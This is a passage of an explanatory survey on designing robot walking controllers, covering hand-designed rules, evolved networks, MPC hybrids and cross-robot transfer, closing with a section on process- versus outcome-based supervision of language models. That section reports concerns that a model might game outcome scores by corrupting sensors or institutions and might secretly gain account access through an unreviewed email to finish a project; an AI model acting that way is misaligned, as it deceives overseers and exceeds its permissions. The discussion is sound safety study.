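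The same laboratory developed Chocolate and ran both studies, so tests by other groups would be valuable. *Automatically designing robot swarms in environments populated by other robots* (2024) also reports that research on automatic swarm design has mostly used identical robots in unchanging surroundings, and instead applies the approach to robots that herd other robots. *Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* (2023) addresses a separate problem, moving swarm software to another type of robot.

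### Gaits with hand-set regularities

Hand-made restrictions do not always give the best results. *Evolving Gaits for Physical Robots with the HyperNEAT Generative Encoding* (Lee, Yosinski and colleagues, 2013) describes gaits evolved for QuadraTot, a four-legged robot with nine joints. An earlier team had evolved gaits for the same robot using a simple formula, constrained by hand to produce regular, coordinated movements.

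HyperNEAT leaves evolution to find the regularities. A small evolved network calculates the weight of each connection in the controller from the positions of the two neurons it joins. If the calculation treats left and right alike, both sides of the robot get matching connections even if no one specified symmetry. The table shows the average speed of the best gaits from 20 runs in simulation and the fastest speed measured on the same real robot.

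| Method | Tests per run | Simulation | Real robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regularities set by hand | 60,000 | 16.7 cm/s | 13.8 cm/s |
| HyperNEAT | 40,000 | 25.4 cm/s | 14.5 cm/s |

HyperNEAT's lead shrank from 52 per cent in simulation to 5 per cent on the robot. That small lead may be due to chance, because it compares the best of 20 different HyperNEAT gaits, at 14.5 centimetres a second, with the best of ten trials of the hand-constrained gait, at 13.8. The hand-constrained gait averaged 12.95 over those trials.

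Most of HyperNEAT's gaits transferred poorly to the real robot. The simulator did not model the robot's motors, which shut down under heavy loads. Lee, Yosinski and colleagues had tried to prevent shutdowns by slowing the rhythm that drove the network and penalising gaits that changed direction too often, but many of the faster gaits still overloaded the motors. HyperNEAT, the freer method, lost more in the transfer, which fits the bias-variance account. But the restriction also excluded so many fast gaits that it gave no advantage on the real robot.

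When the optimiser worked directly on the robot, it had no simulator errors to exploit. In earlier experiments of this kind, HyperNEAT reached 9.7 centimetres a second after 180 tests, while hand-designed formulas with optimised parameters reached 5.8 after 153. Restrictions can also help by leaving the optimiser less to discover. Adams (2006), in *Evolutionary, Developmental Neural Networks for Robust Robotic Control*, modified NEAT to reuse parts of a network for a robot's repeated parts, and this version outperformed ordinary NEAT on a simulated robot.

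### Learned commands for a hand-designed joint controller

The most common hybrid on legged robots is easy to overlook. In most learned walking controllers, the network does not command the motors directly. It outputs a target angle a for each joint, and a hand-designed rule converts this into a torque:

τ = K_p(a − q) − K_d q̇,

where q is the joint's angle, q̇ is its speed, and K_p and K_d are gains set by an engineer. This is Walknet's swing rule with an added damping term.

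*Integrating Model-Based Footstep Planning with Model-Free Reinforcement Learning for Dynamic Legged Locomotion* (Lee, Hong and Kim, 2024) used such a rule on the MIT Humanoid, a two-legged robot. The network issues targets 100 times a second, and the joint rule updates the torques 1,000 times a second with K_p = 30 and K_d = 1. If an impact starts turning a joint at 5 radians a second, the damping term changes the torque by 5 newton-metres before the network can respond.

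The rule does not stop the network from choosing a torque at the moment of each command. Solving the equation for a gives the target that produces any desired torque:

a = q + (τ + K_d q̇)/K_p.

*End-to-End Multi-Task Policy Learning from NMPC for Quadruped Locomotion* (2025) uses this formula to turn an MPC controller's torques into targets for a network to learn. But between commands, each joint has to behave like a damped spring with a fixed stiffness. *Variable Stiffness for Robust Locomotion through Reinforcement Learning* (2025) partly removes this restriction by letting the network set the stiffness as well.

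According to the studies reviewed in *Benchmarking Action Spaces in Reinforcement Learning for Vision-based Robotic Manipulation* (2026), robots learn faster when the network sets targets than when it sets torques. But a study of two-legged walking found that torque control carried over better from simulation to the real robot. A hand-set gain can suit the simulated joint better than the real one, and *Sim-to-Real of Humanoid Locomotion Policies via Joint Torque Space Perturbation Injection* notes that controllers setting target positions remain sensitive to these gains.

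An engineer can also use this layer to make an action impossible. *Towards bridging the gap* (2025) uses a formula that adjusts each target as the joint nears the end of its range, so that a joint at its limit never receives a torque pushing it further. A penalty in the reward would only make such a torque less likely.

### A hand-written plan for the feet

Lee, Hong and Kim also specified by hand where the feet should land. Their planner treats the robot as a weight at a constant height z on a massless leg. If r is the weight's horizontal position and p is the foot's, then

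r̈ = ω²(r − p), with ω = √(g/z).

The body therefore accelerates away from the foot. To come to rest, the robot would have to step on the point ξ = r + ṙ/ω, which is v√(h/g) ahead of the body, the same distance used above for the six-legged robot. Over a step lasting T seconds, the distance from the foot to this point grows by a factor of e^(ωT).

To keep walking, the robot has to step short of this point. If it puts its foot a distance b behind ξ, ξ will be b·e^(ωT) ahead of that foot at the end of the step. The next foot again lands b behind ξ, so the step length is s = b(e^(ωT) − 1). With a height of 0.62 metres and steps lasting 0.35 seconds, e^(ωT) is about 4. Walking at 1.5 metres a second requires steps of 0.525 metres, so each foot should land about 17 centimetres behind ξ.

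Lee, Hong and Kim rewarded the network for landing its feet at the planned places and times, but not for copying the pendulum's motion. The real robot walked at up to 1.5 metres a second on a treadmill.

An explicit plan lets an engineer change the robot's behaviour without retraining it. In simulation, Lee, Hong and Kim continuously recalculated the footholds on rough ground and moved any that fell in a gap to the nearest flat surface. Both this robot and one with no footstep plan had trained only on flat ground, but the robot with the plan stayed up more often, on average. The planner also used a map of the ground's height, which may account for part of the difference.

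The plan also limits what the network learns. It rewards steps of 0.35 seconds, and the trained network kept to this within 0.01 seconds. A quick extra step might save the robot from a fall, but the network would lose reward for taking it at the wrong time.

### Learning from model predictive control

A hand-designed controller can also be used to train a network that then runs without it. In *Reinforcement Learning for Legged Robots*, Miller, Fahmi and colleagues (2023) recorded one minute of a simulated Mini-Cheetah, a small quadruped, walking and turning under an MPC-based controller. They then trained a network with rewards for matching the recorded movements and joint torques. The finished network needs neither the MPC controller nor the recordings.

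To compare the network with MPC, Miller and colleagues made the simulated robot turn faster and faster until it fell. The network managed faster turns when the friction coefficient was below 0.25, even though it had trained only on coefficients between 0.5 and 1.25. MPC managed faster turns at higher friction. With exact measurements of the body's motion, MPC also followed speed commands slightly better, but it did worst when the team added noise. Training with noisy measurements had made the network less sensitive to noise.

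The recordings gave the network a set of physically possible movements, including the torques that produce them. On the real robot, a network trained without the torque rewards shook substantially more. But the recordings contained only walking on flat ground. Although its training included pushes and it withstood some pushes, the network did not learn to take recovery steps when a push moved it far from the recorded motion. Li and colleagues similarly found that controllers on Cassie recovered better when they had learned more kinds of movement.

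A network can also learn movements that its teacher cannot perform. In *RL + Model-based Control*, Kang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) generated new example motions throughout training, using a model that allows the body to rise and fall but not to pitch. An MPC controller with the same model became unstable at higher speeds when bounding or galloping, because both gaits need some pitching. The learned controller managed both gaits at every speed tested. Its reward favoured motions close to the examples but allowed small differences, so it learned to pitch slightly.

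The physics in the model was still useful. Kang and colleagues trained another network on examples from a simpler rule that ignored forces. This network never learned to pronk, a gait in which all four feet leave the ground together, and skated along the floor instead. The model with forces included the body's free fall while the feet were in the air.

In a test with one-second pushes, the network that learned from the better model withstood about as much force as MPC. The network crossed uneven steps much more successfully, but it had trained on such steps and received measurements of the ground around it. The team had modified MPC only to account for differences in height.

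### Learning the disturbance while walking

A third kind of hybrid still uses MPC to control the robot, but learns what the MPC model leaves out. Zhou, Zhang and Tzoumas (2025), in *Adaptive Legged Locomotion via Online Learning for Model Predictive Control*, treated a quadruped as a single rigid body with an unknown disturbance, an extra force and torque. At every step, their program compares the predicted motion with the actual motion and attributes the difference to the disturbance. It then adjusts a model of the disturbance, made from 50 simple functions of the robot's motion and commands, and MPC plans the next step with the updated model.

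In simulation, the robot climbed a 20-degree slope under a constant extra load equal to the weight of 8 kilograms. Learning the disturbance reduced the average position error by 67 per cent compared with ordinary MPC. A simpler method estimates the disturbance as a single value, constant over the whole planning period, much as an integral term adapts to a steady push. On rough ground with a force that pushed the robot both down and along, the full method's error was 21 per cent lower than the simpler method's. With no extra force, all three methods did about equally well.

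Zhou, Zhang and Tzoumas also give a mathematical guarantee, which assumes that the learned functions can represent the disturbance and that the system remains stable. Under these assumptions, the total extra cost over T steps, compared with a controller that knew the disturbance in advance, grows no faster than T^(3/4). The bound on the average extra cost per step therefore shrinks as T^(−1/4), so halving it takes 16 times as many steps. The guarantee does not rule out a fall, because it assumes stability.

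The hand-made model lets the robot walk before it has learned anything, and MPC keeps the planned forces within set limits. But a separate program decides when and where the feet should land, and the learned part can only correct the forces on the body. In some tests with heavy loads on rough ground or changing friction, the method failed when a foot landed unexpectedly or its planned position changed suddenly. The separately planned footsteps restrict this controller much as a fixed trajectory restricted the racing drones.

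*RL-Augmented MPC for Non-Gaited Legged and Hybrid Locomotion* (2026) reverses the arrangement by placing a learned policy above MPC. The policy can time the steps irregularly, while MPC works out the movements within the robot's physical limits. The approach worked on simulated and real-world-scale robots weighing 50 to 120 kilograms, and it transferred to new settings without retraining or domain randomisation.

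## Which carries over to new bodies and new terrain?

Suppose an engineer moves the cruise control from a car to a lorry. The lorry has the same engine but three times the mass, so each command has a third of the effect:

dx/dt = −ax + u/3 + d.

With a = 1 and d = 10 as before, a gain of K = 9 left a steady error of 1 in the car. In the lorry, the same gain leaves an error of 10/(1 + 3), or 2.5, so the finished rule still works, but less well. An engineer who repeats the tuning will raise K to 27 and bring the error back to 1. If the rule has an integral term and the loop stays stable, the error will disappear in either vehicle without retuning.

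Three things can therefore carry over to a new machine: the finished controller, the procedure that produced it, and an ability to adapt during use. Each can carry over with hand-designed controllers as well as optimised ones. Kennaway's hand-design procedure, for example, also worked for versions of Archy with four, eight and ten legs. Most experiments test only one of the three, and success with one is weak evidence that the others will carry over.

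### Moving swarm software to a larger robot

*Automatic off-line design of robot swarms* tests both the finished controller and the design procedure, using two robots, the e-puck and the Mercator. The Mercator is about three times as large, drives three times as fast and senses about three times as far, and the team enlarged its arena to match. In each control step of a tenth of a second, an e-puck can move 1 centimetre and a Mercator 3 centimetres, which is roughly the same fraction of each robot's size, so for the purposes of control the two are almost scale copies of each other.

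Chocolate assembles controllers from hand-written modules, while EvoStick evolves neural networks. Researchers used each method to design ten controllers for each of two robot types on each of three tasks, 120 in all. They then ran the controllers on swarms of three robots, using both the type each controller was designed for and the other type.

In simulation, EvoStick's networks beat Chocolate's controllers on the robot the networks had evolved for, but did worse than Chocolate's on the other robot. The same reversal happens when networks move from simulation to reality, but here switching simulated robots was enough to cause it. In reality, both kinds of controller performed worse when moved to a different robot, but the drop was smaller for Chocolate's.

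Rerunning the design method for the new robot gave the best results, even though both methods had been developed for the e-puck and nobody had adapted them to the Mercator. The study was small, with three robots per swarm, but it suggests that engineers should rerun the procedure when they have the resources.

Rerunning the search is harder when bodies evolve too. Van Diggelen points out in *Robots Need Some Education* (2025) that each new body needs its own controller, so every offspring has to learn to move before its body can be evaluated fairly. This learning adds a great deal of computation and can bias evolution towards simple bodies that learn quickly and bodies that exploit errors in the simulator.

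### Robots that grow legs during a trial

A change of body can also be part of the procedure. Bongard (2011), in *Morphological change in machines accelerates the evolution of robust behavior*, evolved controllers for simulated robots that grew legs as they moved. The robots had to reach a light 20 metres away within a fixed time, and evolution went through four phases:

1. Each robot began its trial with a legless, eel-like body and grew legs gradually, standing upright only at the end.
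2. Once a controller had reached the light, the legs grew within the first two-thirds of the trial.
3. After the next success, they grew within the first third.
4. Finally, the robot had upright legs from the start.

Each change usually made the existing controllers worse, and evolution continued until one reached the light again.

Bongard compared this with four other versions. In one, the robot had upright legs throughout evolution. In two others, it always had legs, but the legs began flat against the ground and became upright, either during each trial or only from one phase to the next. In the last, the body went from legless to legged over the four phases but never changed during a trial. Bongard tested all five versions on two robots, one with four legs and one with six, and with five positions for the light. Each combination was run 100 times, for a total of 5,000 runs.

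For the six-legged robot, evolution produced a successful controller significantly sooner in all five tasks when the robot grew legs during the trial than when it had a fixed upright body. For the four-legged robot, the difference was significant only in the hardest task, which required the sharpest turn. Evolution was slower when the body changed from legless to legged only between phases than when it never changed.

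Bongard argues that a controller that has worked throughout the growth of the legs has already handled every stage of the body, so the next phase only requires it to balance upright for longer. If the body changes only between phases, the same commands suddenly produce unfamiliar sensor readings. A further experiment supports this explanation, because evolution was fast under a different growth schedule that also included the upright body in the first phase, but slow when that body first appeared in the second phase.

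To measure robustness, Bongard gave each final controller 100 more trials with small random disturbances. Controllers whose ancestors had grown legs lost less of their performance than those evolved on a fixed body. Bongard suggests this is because the ancestors had to keep moving towards the light while the relationship between commands and sensor readings changed, as it does under a disturbance. Jakobi's varied trials work in a similar way but require extra testing, whereas Bongard's robots became more robust with fewer tests.

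The gait may also have helped. Robots descended from legless ancestors still used their spines to move forward and seemed to use their legs mainly for balance. If that gait is steadier, an engineer could specify it directly and leave out the growing legs. The disturbance tests used only the final, upright body, so they don't show that the controllers would work on a different one.

### One controller for many robots

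A single controller for many robots has to cope with different numbers of joints. The Unified Robot Morphology Architecture (URMA), a neural network design, does this by giving the network a description of each joint, such as its axis and its motor's maximum torque. The network turns the description of joint j into a list of weights αⱼ, and the joint's sensor readings oⱼ into a list of features f(oⱼ). It then multiplies the two lists entry by entry and adds the results for all the joints:

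z = Σⱼ αⱼ f(oⱼ).

The list z has the same length whether the robot has 12 joints or 30. The rest of the network combines z with readings from the body and uses each joint's description again to calculate that joint's command.

The original URMA trained on 16 robots and scored zero on the Unitree H1, a humanoid that was not among them. Bohlinger and Peters (2025), in *Multi-Embodiment Locomotion at Scale with extreme Embodiment Randomization*, trained an improved version on 50 legged robots, including 15 quadrupeds and 23 humanoids. They randomly varied the robots' dimensions, masses and motors, which produced up to 10 million different bodies in one training run. To test the controller on new robots, they trained it on 49 and ran it on the real robot they had left out:

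- It controlled the Unitree Go2, a quadruped, very well, even when people pushed the robot or pulled its legs.
- It did equally well on the Silver Badger, a quadruped with a spine joint that no training robot had.
- On the Booster T1, a humanoid, it walked forwards and sideways reliably but regularly fell when turning or walking backwards.
- On the H1, it was too unstable to use.

When Bohlinger and Peters added the H1 robot to the training set, the new controller walked well on it in every direction. Training on millions of variants of the other 49 robots had not been enough to achieve this.

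*Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion* (2025) measures how performance on new robots depends on the number of training robots. A program generated 1,012 robots, split about equally between humanoids, quadrupeds and six-legged robots. The team set aside about a fifth for testing, trained a separate expert controller for each robot, then trained one URMA network to imitate the experts.

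Training on all the available robots instead of 5 per cent of them could double the reward on new robots of the same class. The improvement levelled off at about 100 training robots for quadrupeds and six-legged robots, but continued for humanoids. The best network, trained on 817 robots, also controlled a real Go2 on grass, cobblestones and gravel, and a real H1 on a flat laboratory floor, though the H1 walked less well. The network may have succeeded where Bohlinger and Peters's controller failed because it trained on many more humanoid designs, but the tests differed, and it trained only on flat ground.

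Picking numbers at random is not enough to generate humanoids, because some combinations are physically impossible. A body's moments of inertia measure how hard it is to start turning it about each of three axes, and none of them can exceed the sum of the other two. If a robot's thigh has moments of 1, 1 and 1.9, raising the last by 10 per cent gives 2.09, which is over the limit of 2. In *Scalable and General Whole-Body Control for Cross-Humanoid Locomotion*, Xue, Lin and colleagues (2026) avoid this by describing each body part's distribution of mass with a matrix J = LLᵀ and randomising a factor of it, so that the result is always physically possible.

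Their controller worked on seven different real humanoids without retraining. On twelve simulated ones, it reached about 85 per cent of the performance of controllers trained specially for each robot. With further training on a particular robot, it outperformed those specialised controllers by up to 10 per cent. A finished controller can therefore also be a good starting point for rerunning the procedure.

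*PolyMorph* (Oh, Jeon and colleagues, 2026) reports outdoor success rates for one controller trained on two-, three- and four-legged robots. The controller ran on two real quadrupeds that could also walk on fewer legs. Each robot had to complete a 50-metre route with slopes, steps and uneven ground, without seeing the terrain.

| How the robot walked | Trials completed |
|---|---|
| On four legs | 20 of 20 |
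| On three legs | 20 of 20 |
| On two legs | 9 of 10 |
| On three legs, in an arrangement not used in training | 7 of 10 |

In the failed trials with the new arrangement, the robot didn't lift a foot high enough and caught it on a branch or a raised edge. The controller was trained on simulated quadrupeds weighing between 11 and 52 kilograms. In simulation, it followed speed commands as accurately on a new 70-kilogram quadruped as on familiar ones, but less accurately on a 2.5-kilogram one. Oh and colleagues conclude that the controller is reliable only within the range of bodies it was trained on.

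### Finding a new gait after an injury

A robot that breaks a leg has a new body that its designers may never have considered. In *Robots that can adapt like animals*, Cully, Clune and colleagues (2014) give a robot a collection of gaits to try when this happens, a method they call Intelligent Trial and Error.

The collection comes from simulations of the undamaged robot. For a six-legged robot, 36 numbers describe a gait, and an optimiser looks for the fastest gait for each pattern of leg use. A pattern is the percentage of time each leg spends on the ground, rounded to 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100. Six legs with five possible values each give 5⁶, or 15,625, patterns. The optimiser found gaits for about 13,000 of them, and the resulting map lists each gait with its pattern and predicted speed.

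If the robot slows down after an injury, a program searches the map:

1. It chooses the gait g with the highest value of μ(g) + κσ(g), where μ is the predicted speed, σ is the uncertainty of the prediction and κ sets how much uncertainty counts in a gait's favour.
2. The robot tries the gait and measures its speed with a camera.
3. The program corrects its prediction for that gait, and makes smaller corrections for gaits with similar patterns of leg use.
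4. It repeats these steps until a gait's measured speed is more than 90 per cent of the best speed it still predicts for any gait.

Suppose the map predicts 0.30 metres a second for gait A, 0.29 for a similar gait B and 0.25 for gait C, which hardly uses the left middle leg. That leg has broken off, so the robot reaches only 0.05 with gait A. The program lowers its prediction for B to perhaps 0.08 and tries C next. If C reaches 0.24, the search ends without the program needing to identify the missing leg.

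Cully and colleagues tested this on a real robot, with 40 experiments for each condition. The table compares the median speed after adaptation with the speed of a standard hand-designed gait in which the legs move in two groups of three.

| Condition | Hand-designed gait | After adaptation |
|---|---|---|
| Undamaged | 0.24 m/s | 0.32 m/s |
| One leg shortened by half | 0.04 m/s | 0.24 m/s |
| One leg without power | 0.03 m/s | 0.22 m/s |
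| One leg missing | 0.04 m/s | 0.21 m/s |
| Two legs missing | 0.05 m/s | 0.17 m/s |
| One leg with a makeshift repair | 0.12 m/s | 0.30 m/s |

Across the four kinds of damage, the robot typically recovered in about a minute and eight trials. When the program searched over the 36 numbers directly, without the map, it did not find a working gait.

The hand-designed gait could not adapt, so these results show that searching for a new gait helps, not that evolution designs better gaits than people do. Walknet, which is also hand-designed, keeps walking after losing a leg because its legs respond to one another. An engineer could also fill a map with hand-designed gaits and search it the same way, although writing 13,000 of them would be impractical.

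*Automating Damage Recovery in a Legged Robot* (Pouroullis, Blore and colleagues, University of Cape Town, 2025) tested the method with five kinds of controller and maps of 5,000 to 40,000 gaits. The researchers locked one or two legs of a simulated six-legged robot in a raised position. In every case of damage, neural networks whose wiring had also evolved, with a map of 10,000 gaits, had the highest average speed. They reached 68% of the maximum speed.

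Larger maps did not help, perhaps because every map was built with 40 million simulated tests, whatever its size. That is 8,000 tests for each place in the smallest map but only 1,000 in the largest. The same simulator produced the map and the damaged robot, so there was no reality gap in addition to the damage.

A neural network can also adapt without a map if it has a memory of what happened after its earlier commands. In *LocoFormer*, Liu, Pathak and Agarwal (2025) trained a controller on about 100,000 generated robots without specifying which body it was controlling. It can use up to about 18 seconds of past movement, including movement before a fall, whereas most learned walking controllers use a few hundred milliseconds.

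When the team locked one knee of a real four-legged robot, the robot tipped forwards, then shifted its weight back and walked on three legs within two or three seconds. Training had included no three-legged robots. In another test, a robot walking on two legs without ankles fell at first but walked steadily on its third attempt. These demonstrations have no failure rates, so nobody can yet compare their reliability with the results of the hundreds of trials that Cully and colleagues ran. Searching a map takes longer, but it can provide a record of which gaits the robot tried and how fast each one was.

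### Rough ground

New terrain changes what happens at the feet, even if the body stays the same. A very simple controller can cope with some of this. Solomon, Locascio and Hartmann (2013), in *Linear reactive control for efficient 2D and 3D bipedal walking*, simulated two-legged robots in which each motor's command is a weighted sum of sensor readings:

uᵢ = bᵢ + Σⱼ wᵢⱼ sⱼ.

Here sⱼ is a reading, such as a joint's angle or speed, and evolution sets the weights wᵢⱼ and the constants bᵢ. Walknet's swing rule has the same form, since k(q* − q) is a constant minus k times a reading. The simpler of the two robots has only 96 numbers to set, with every reading connected to all six motors.

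The controller has no memory, no internal rhythm and no view of the ground, but it walked over random slopes of up to 10 degrees. From one step to the next, the ground's height varied with a standard deviation of 5.4 per cent of leg length, or about 5 centimetres for a robot with human proportions. The robot tested moved in only two dimensions, so it could not fall sideways. A three-dimensional version walked on ground where the same measure was 2.0 per cent.

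People chose much of the controller's structure. For example, Solomon and colleagues made the motors control the angle of the upper body relative to gravity and the angle between the legs, instead of each hip separately. This let the robot walk with fixed target angles. As with the AIBO gaits, evolution only had to find good numbers for a form that people had designed.

For some of the three-dimensional runs, the team made the ground rougher as the robot went along. Ground that is too hard at the start is a poor test, because every untrained controller falls at once and the scores hardly differ. A terrain curriculum avoids this by starting with easy ground. In *PolyMorph*, a difficulty factor c rises towards 1 during training, with each new value equal to the old one raised to a power γ between 0 and 1. The roughness of the ground is

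easy + c × (hard − easy).

If c starts at 0.1 and γ is 0.5, its next values are 0.32, 0.56 and 0.75. This schedule doesn't depend on how well the robots perform. Bohlinger and Peters instead raise the difficulty after a successful trial and lower it after a failure. This gives robots that are harder to control, especially humanoids, more time on easy ground.

By 2020, terrain curricula were already producing robust walking. That year, Joonho Lee and colleagues trained a controller for the ANYmal robot on simulated hills, steps and stairs. The controller used recent readings from the robot's joints and body, with no visual input. The real robot walked through mud, snow and rubble, none of which had been in the simulator.

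A robot that can't see a gap may step into it, so many newer controllers also use a map of the ground's height. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* (2025) describes a network that uses the robot's movement to determine which points on the map matter most. Its successor, *Agile and Generalized Legged Locomotion via Attention-Based Neural Map Encoding* (2026), describes a network that also uses the overall shape of the terrain, so a single controller can move differently on different kinds of ground. In the team's experiments, the controller remained agile and generalised well to terrain it had not been trained on.

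### Variety in training or the structure of the controller?

The controllers that carried over best had both varied training and specialised networks. To find out which matters more, researchers have to change one and keep the other fixed.

In *Towards Embodiment Scaling Laws in Robot Locomotion*, researchers kept only 5 per cent of the training robots and gave a network more and more recordings of them. Its performance on new robots soon stopped improving and stayed well below that of the same kind of network trained on more robots. The benefit of training on more robots therefore came from the variety of bodies, not the amount of data.

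Liu and colleagues kept the variety fixed and changed the network. They tested each controller on ten simulated robots it had not trained on, with a score of 1 for reaching the goal. The table also shows results for TRON1, a two-legged robot without ankles.

| Controller | Average of ten robots | TRON1 |
|---|---|---|
| LocoFormer | 0.96 | 0.87 |
| LocoFormer after five seconds of practice | 0.98 | 0.96 |
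| Short memory, with a description of the body | 0.78 | 0.07 |
| A standard recurrent network | 0.37 | 0.03 |
| Trained on the test robot itself | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The recurrent network trained under the same conditions as LocoFormer, so varied training alone was not enough. Wide variety can even hurt a controller that cannot distinguish one situation from another, as in the earlier friction example.

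Tests on terrain also show an effect of network structure. *Attention-Based Map Encoding for Learning Generalized Legged Locomotion* reports that three alternatives to part of its network all did substantially worse on unfamiliar ground. Oh and colleagues compared PolyMorph's network, which uses a diagram of how the robot's parts connect, with a version that puts all the measurements into one long list. PolyMorph completed the test on all four new robots, while the version without the diagram fell on one and the original URMA fell on two. As in other comparisons, each team had more reason to perfect its own network than the alternatives.

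Some of the improvement came from how training was divided among the robots, rather than from variety or structure. When PolyMorph trained equally on every robot, the humanoid Atlas failed to learn because easier robots dominated the training. Atlas learned to walk after Oh and colleagues chose half of the training robots at random and the other half with a probability proportional to e⁻ʳ, where r is the robot's current reward. In the second half, a robot whose reward is 1 point lower than another's gets about 2.7 times as much training.

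PolyMorph also includes a hand-written formula that carries over to new robots without any training. Like most learned walking controllers, PolyMorph sends target angles to a feedback rule at each joint. Engineers normally tune the gain of this rule for each robot, but Oh and colleagues calculate it from the robot's design file. Their formula gives a gain of about 1.9 times the robot's mass in kilograms, which is 21 for the 11-kilogram Mini-Cheetah and 100 for the 52-kilogram ANYmal. The hand-tuned values were 20 and 80.

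The formula includes mass as a term, so it can be applied to a robot of any mass, though it won't necessarily give good results for all of them. The network has to learn the effects of mass from examples. The team used the formula unchanged on the 2.5-kilogram robot, which moved less accurately, but the experiment doesn't show whether the formula or the network was responsible.

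## Should AI models be trained on their steps or their results?

A language model usually solves a maths problem by writing out its working and then an answer. Reinforcement learning can reward it for a correct answer, which specifies an outcome, or for each correct step of the working. Rewarding steps is closer to specifying a method, although nobody writes the method down beforehand as an engineer writes a control law. Instead, people or a second model trained for the task mark the steps after the first model has produced them.

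Rewarding only correct answers can reinforce a faulty method. For example, striking out both sixes in 16/64 gives 1/4, which is correct, but striking out both threes in 13/36 gives 1/6, which is wrong. Anyone marking the working would reject this method, but if the training problems include 16/64 and not 13/36, a reward for correct answers strengthens it, much as testing on a single hill favoured a constant command to the engine.

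### The argument for supervising the process

Stuhlmüller and Byun of Ought, a research organisation, describe the two approaches in *Supervise Process, Not Outcomes* (2022). In outcome-based supervision, an optimiser adjusts the whole system according to how well its results score. In process-based supervision, people divide a task into smaller steps that make sense on their own, and judge whether each step is the right thing to do. Similarly, engineers had reason to expect the James Webb Space Telescope to work because they understood its parts and the plan for deploying it, not because they had watched many similar telescopes.

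A question-answering system can use either approach. The outcome-based version is one network that learns to turn questions into answers. The process-based version has separate networks for writing search queries, selecting relevant passages and summarising them, and each learns its task from human demonstrations or feedback. WebGPT falls in between, because it learned to write whatever queries led to highly rated final answers.

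Dividing a system into parts does not guarantee that people can understand each part. MuZero, a program that plays Go and chess at expert level, has three networks, one of which looks like a model of the game. But an optimiser trained all three together to predict rewards and choose good moves, so that network need not represent the game in a way a person would recognise.

Stuhlmüller and Byun had two main reasons for preferring process. The first was that some outcomes arrive too late to be useful. Nobody can score a 30-year forecast for 30 years, but a person can check today whether the forecaster used sound evidence. The second was that a system can't game an outcome measure if there isn't one. They expected that capable systems would eventually find it easier to raise a score by corrupting sensors or institutions than by doing what people wanted.

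They also accepted that training a whole system end to end almost always improves any single measure but destroys the separate meaning of the parts. Image recognition and language processing both began with more structured systems, which lost to end-to-end ones. Ought hoped that a process-based system could protect itself, with one part rejecting any change that blurred the roles of the others. A commenter doubted that the people running such a system would keep this rule when breaking it gave better results, and suggested that cost might keep the parts separate instead. For example, a company making robot arms could join a general vision network to a general movement network, with the training costs spread across many other products.

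Another commenter questioned whether process-based systems are easier to make safe. A program with thousands of hand-written lines can also fail catastrophically on inputs chosen to break it, and the commenter thought such inputs are probably harder to find automatically than for a learned system. If so, people might do better to spend their limited time specifying the outcome.

The experiments on walking robots support only part of this. Shi and colleagues' learned adversaries toppled a robot under hand-designed MPC as well as robots under learned controllers, so an automatic search can find failures in either kind of controller. The commenter's comparison also does not quite fit the proposal, because many of the parts would be neural networks. Testers could search each part for failures separately, but they would miss any that arise only when the parts interact.

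### Which part of the proposal makes a model safer?

In one proposal, a model works on a long project by thinking, writing down its next step, carrying it out and then thinking again. People audit some of the written steps and use their verdicts to train the model. Being able to read the steps does not guarantee that the model is safe. A critic of a later version of the proposal pointed out that each written step is only the product of processing that nobody sees. In that version, a model could think unobserved for five hours and then propose sending one email.

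The critic concluded that the safety comes from a training rule that the verdict on a step must not depend on what happens after the model takes it. Suppose the email persuades a supplier to give the model access to an account, and this access later helps it finish the project. Ordinary reinforcement learning tends to strengthen the actions that led to the success, including the email. If an auditor judges the email before anyone sends it, the later success has no effect on training. The model then gets no reward for gaining access unless the auditor foresees this and approves.

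This removes one cause of dangerous behaviour but leaves others. A capable model might still develop aims that reach beyond the next verdict, because steps that look good to an auditor usually do have good effects, and training on verdicts would not separate looking good from having good effects. The critic also expected the rule to make advanced models much less useful. If a model designing an aircraft proposes asking a bolt supplier what temperature it uses to temper its steel, the auditor must tell this question from thousands of similar ones that would not help. That may require knowing the design almost as well as the model does.

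### Marking the working in maths problems

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) was the first thorough comparison of the two kinds of supervision on a language task. The researchers used primary-school word problems and measured how often a model's final answer was wrong. They also asked people to check the working behind correct answers, because faulty working is hard to detect when the answer is right.

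For outcome-based training, the researchers showed a model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each training problem, and trained it on the solutions that reached the right answer. They repeated this for several rounds. For process-based training, they taught the model to imitate step-by-step solutions that people had written.

In testing, each model again wrote 96 solutions to a problem. The team chose one by taking the most common answer or by using a reward model, a second network that scores solutions. One reward model learned to predict whether the final answer was right, and another learned from human labels whether the steps so far were right.

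| Training | How the team chose a solution | Wrong answers | Faulty working behind right answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome-based | Commonest answer | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Process-based | Commonest answer | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Outcome-based | Reward model for answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Process-based | Reward model for answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Process-based | Reward model for steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

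The kind of training made little difference to the share of wrong answers, but process-based training produced far less faulty working. The figures in the last column are imprecise because the people checking the working often disagreed. The 19.8 per cent would be 7.9 per cent if both checkers had to find a mistake and 31.7 per cent if one was enough.

The reward model for answers unexpectedly gave scores that agreed more closely with human judgements of the steps than with the right-or-wrong answers it had learned from. When Uesato and colleagues used it to reward a model that had never trained on human working, faulty working fell to 5.5 per cent. A reward model trained only on outcomes can therefore end up rewarding good steps, although this may depend on the type of problem.

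In *Let's Verify Step by Step*, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues (2023) used harder problems, a stronger model and many more labels. People marked about 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions as positive, negative or neutral, usually stopping at the first mistake. The resulting reward model estimates the probability that each step is correct and multiplies these probabilities to score the solution, so one doubtful step can greatly lower the score. Ten steps at 0.98 each score 0.82, while nine at 0.99 and one at 0.3 score 0.27.

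The team used this reward model to choose among many solutions to each problem and got 78.2 per cent of 500 test problems right. On 234 questions from recent exams, which the model could not have seen before, the reward model for steps selected a correct solution 72.9 per cent of the time, compared with 63.8 per cent for a reward model for answers and 61.3 per cent for taking the most common answer.

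The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues repeated the comparison on a smaller scale, using the same solutions for both. The large reward model, rather than people, supplied the labels, and labelling steps still worked better than labelling outcomes. They think this is because step labels locate the mistake. If a ten-step solution goes wrong at step seven, an outcome label records only that the solution failed, while step labels mark the first six steps as correct and the seventh as wrong.

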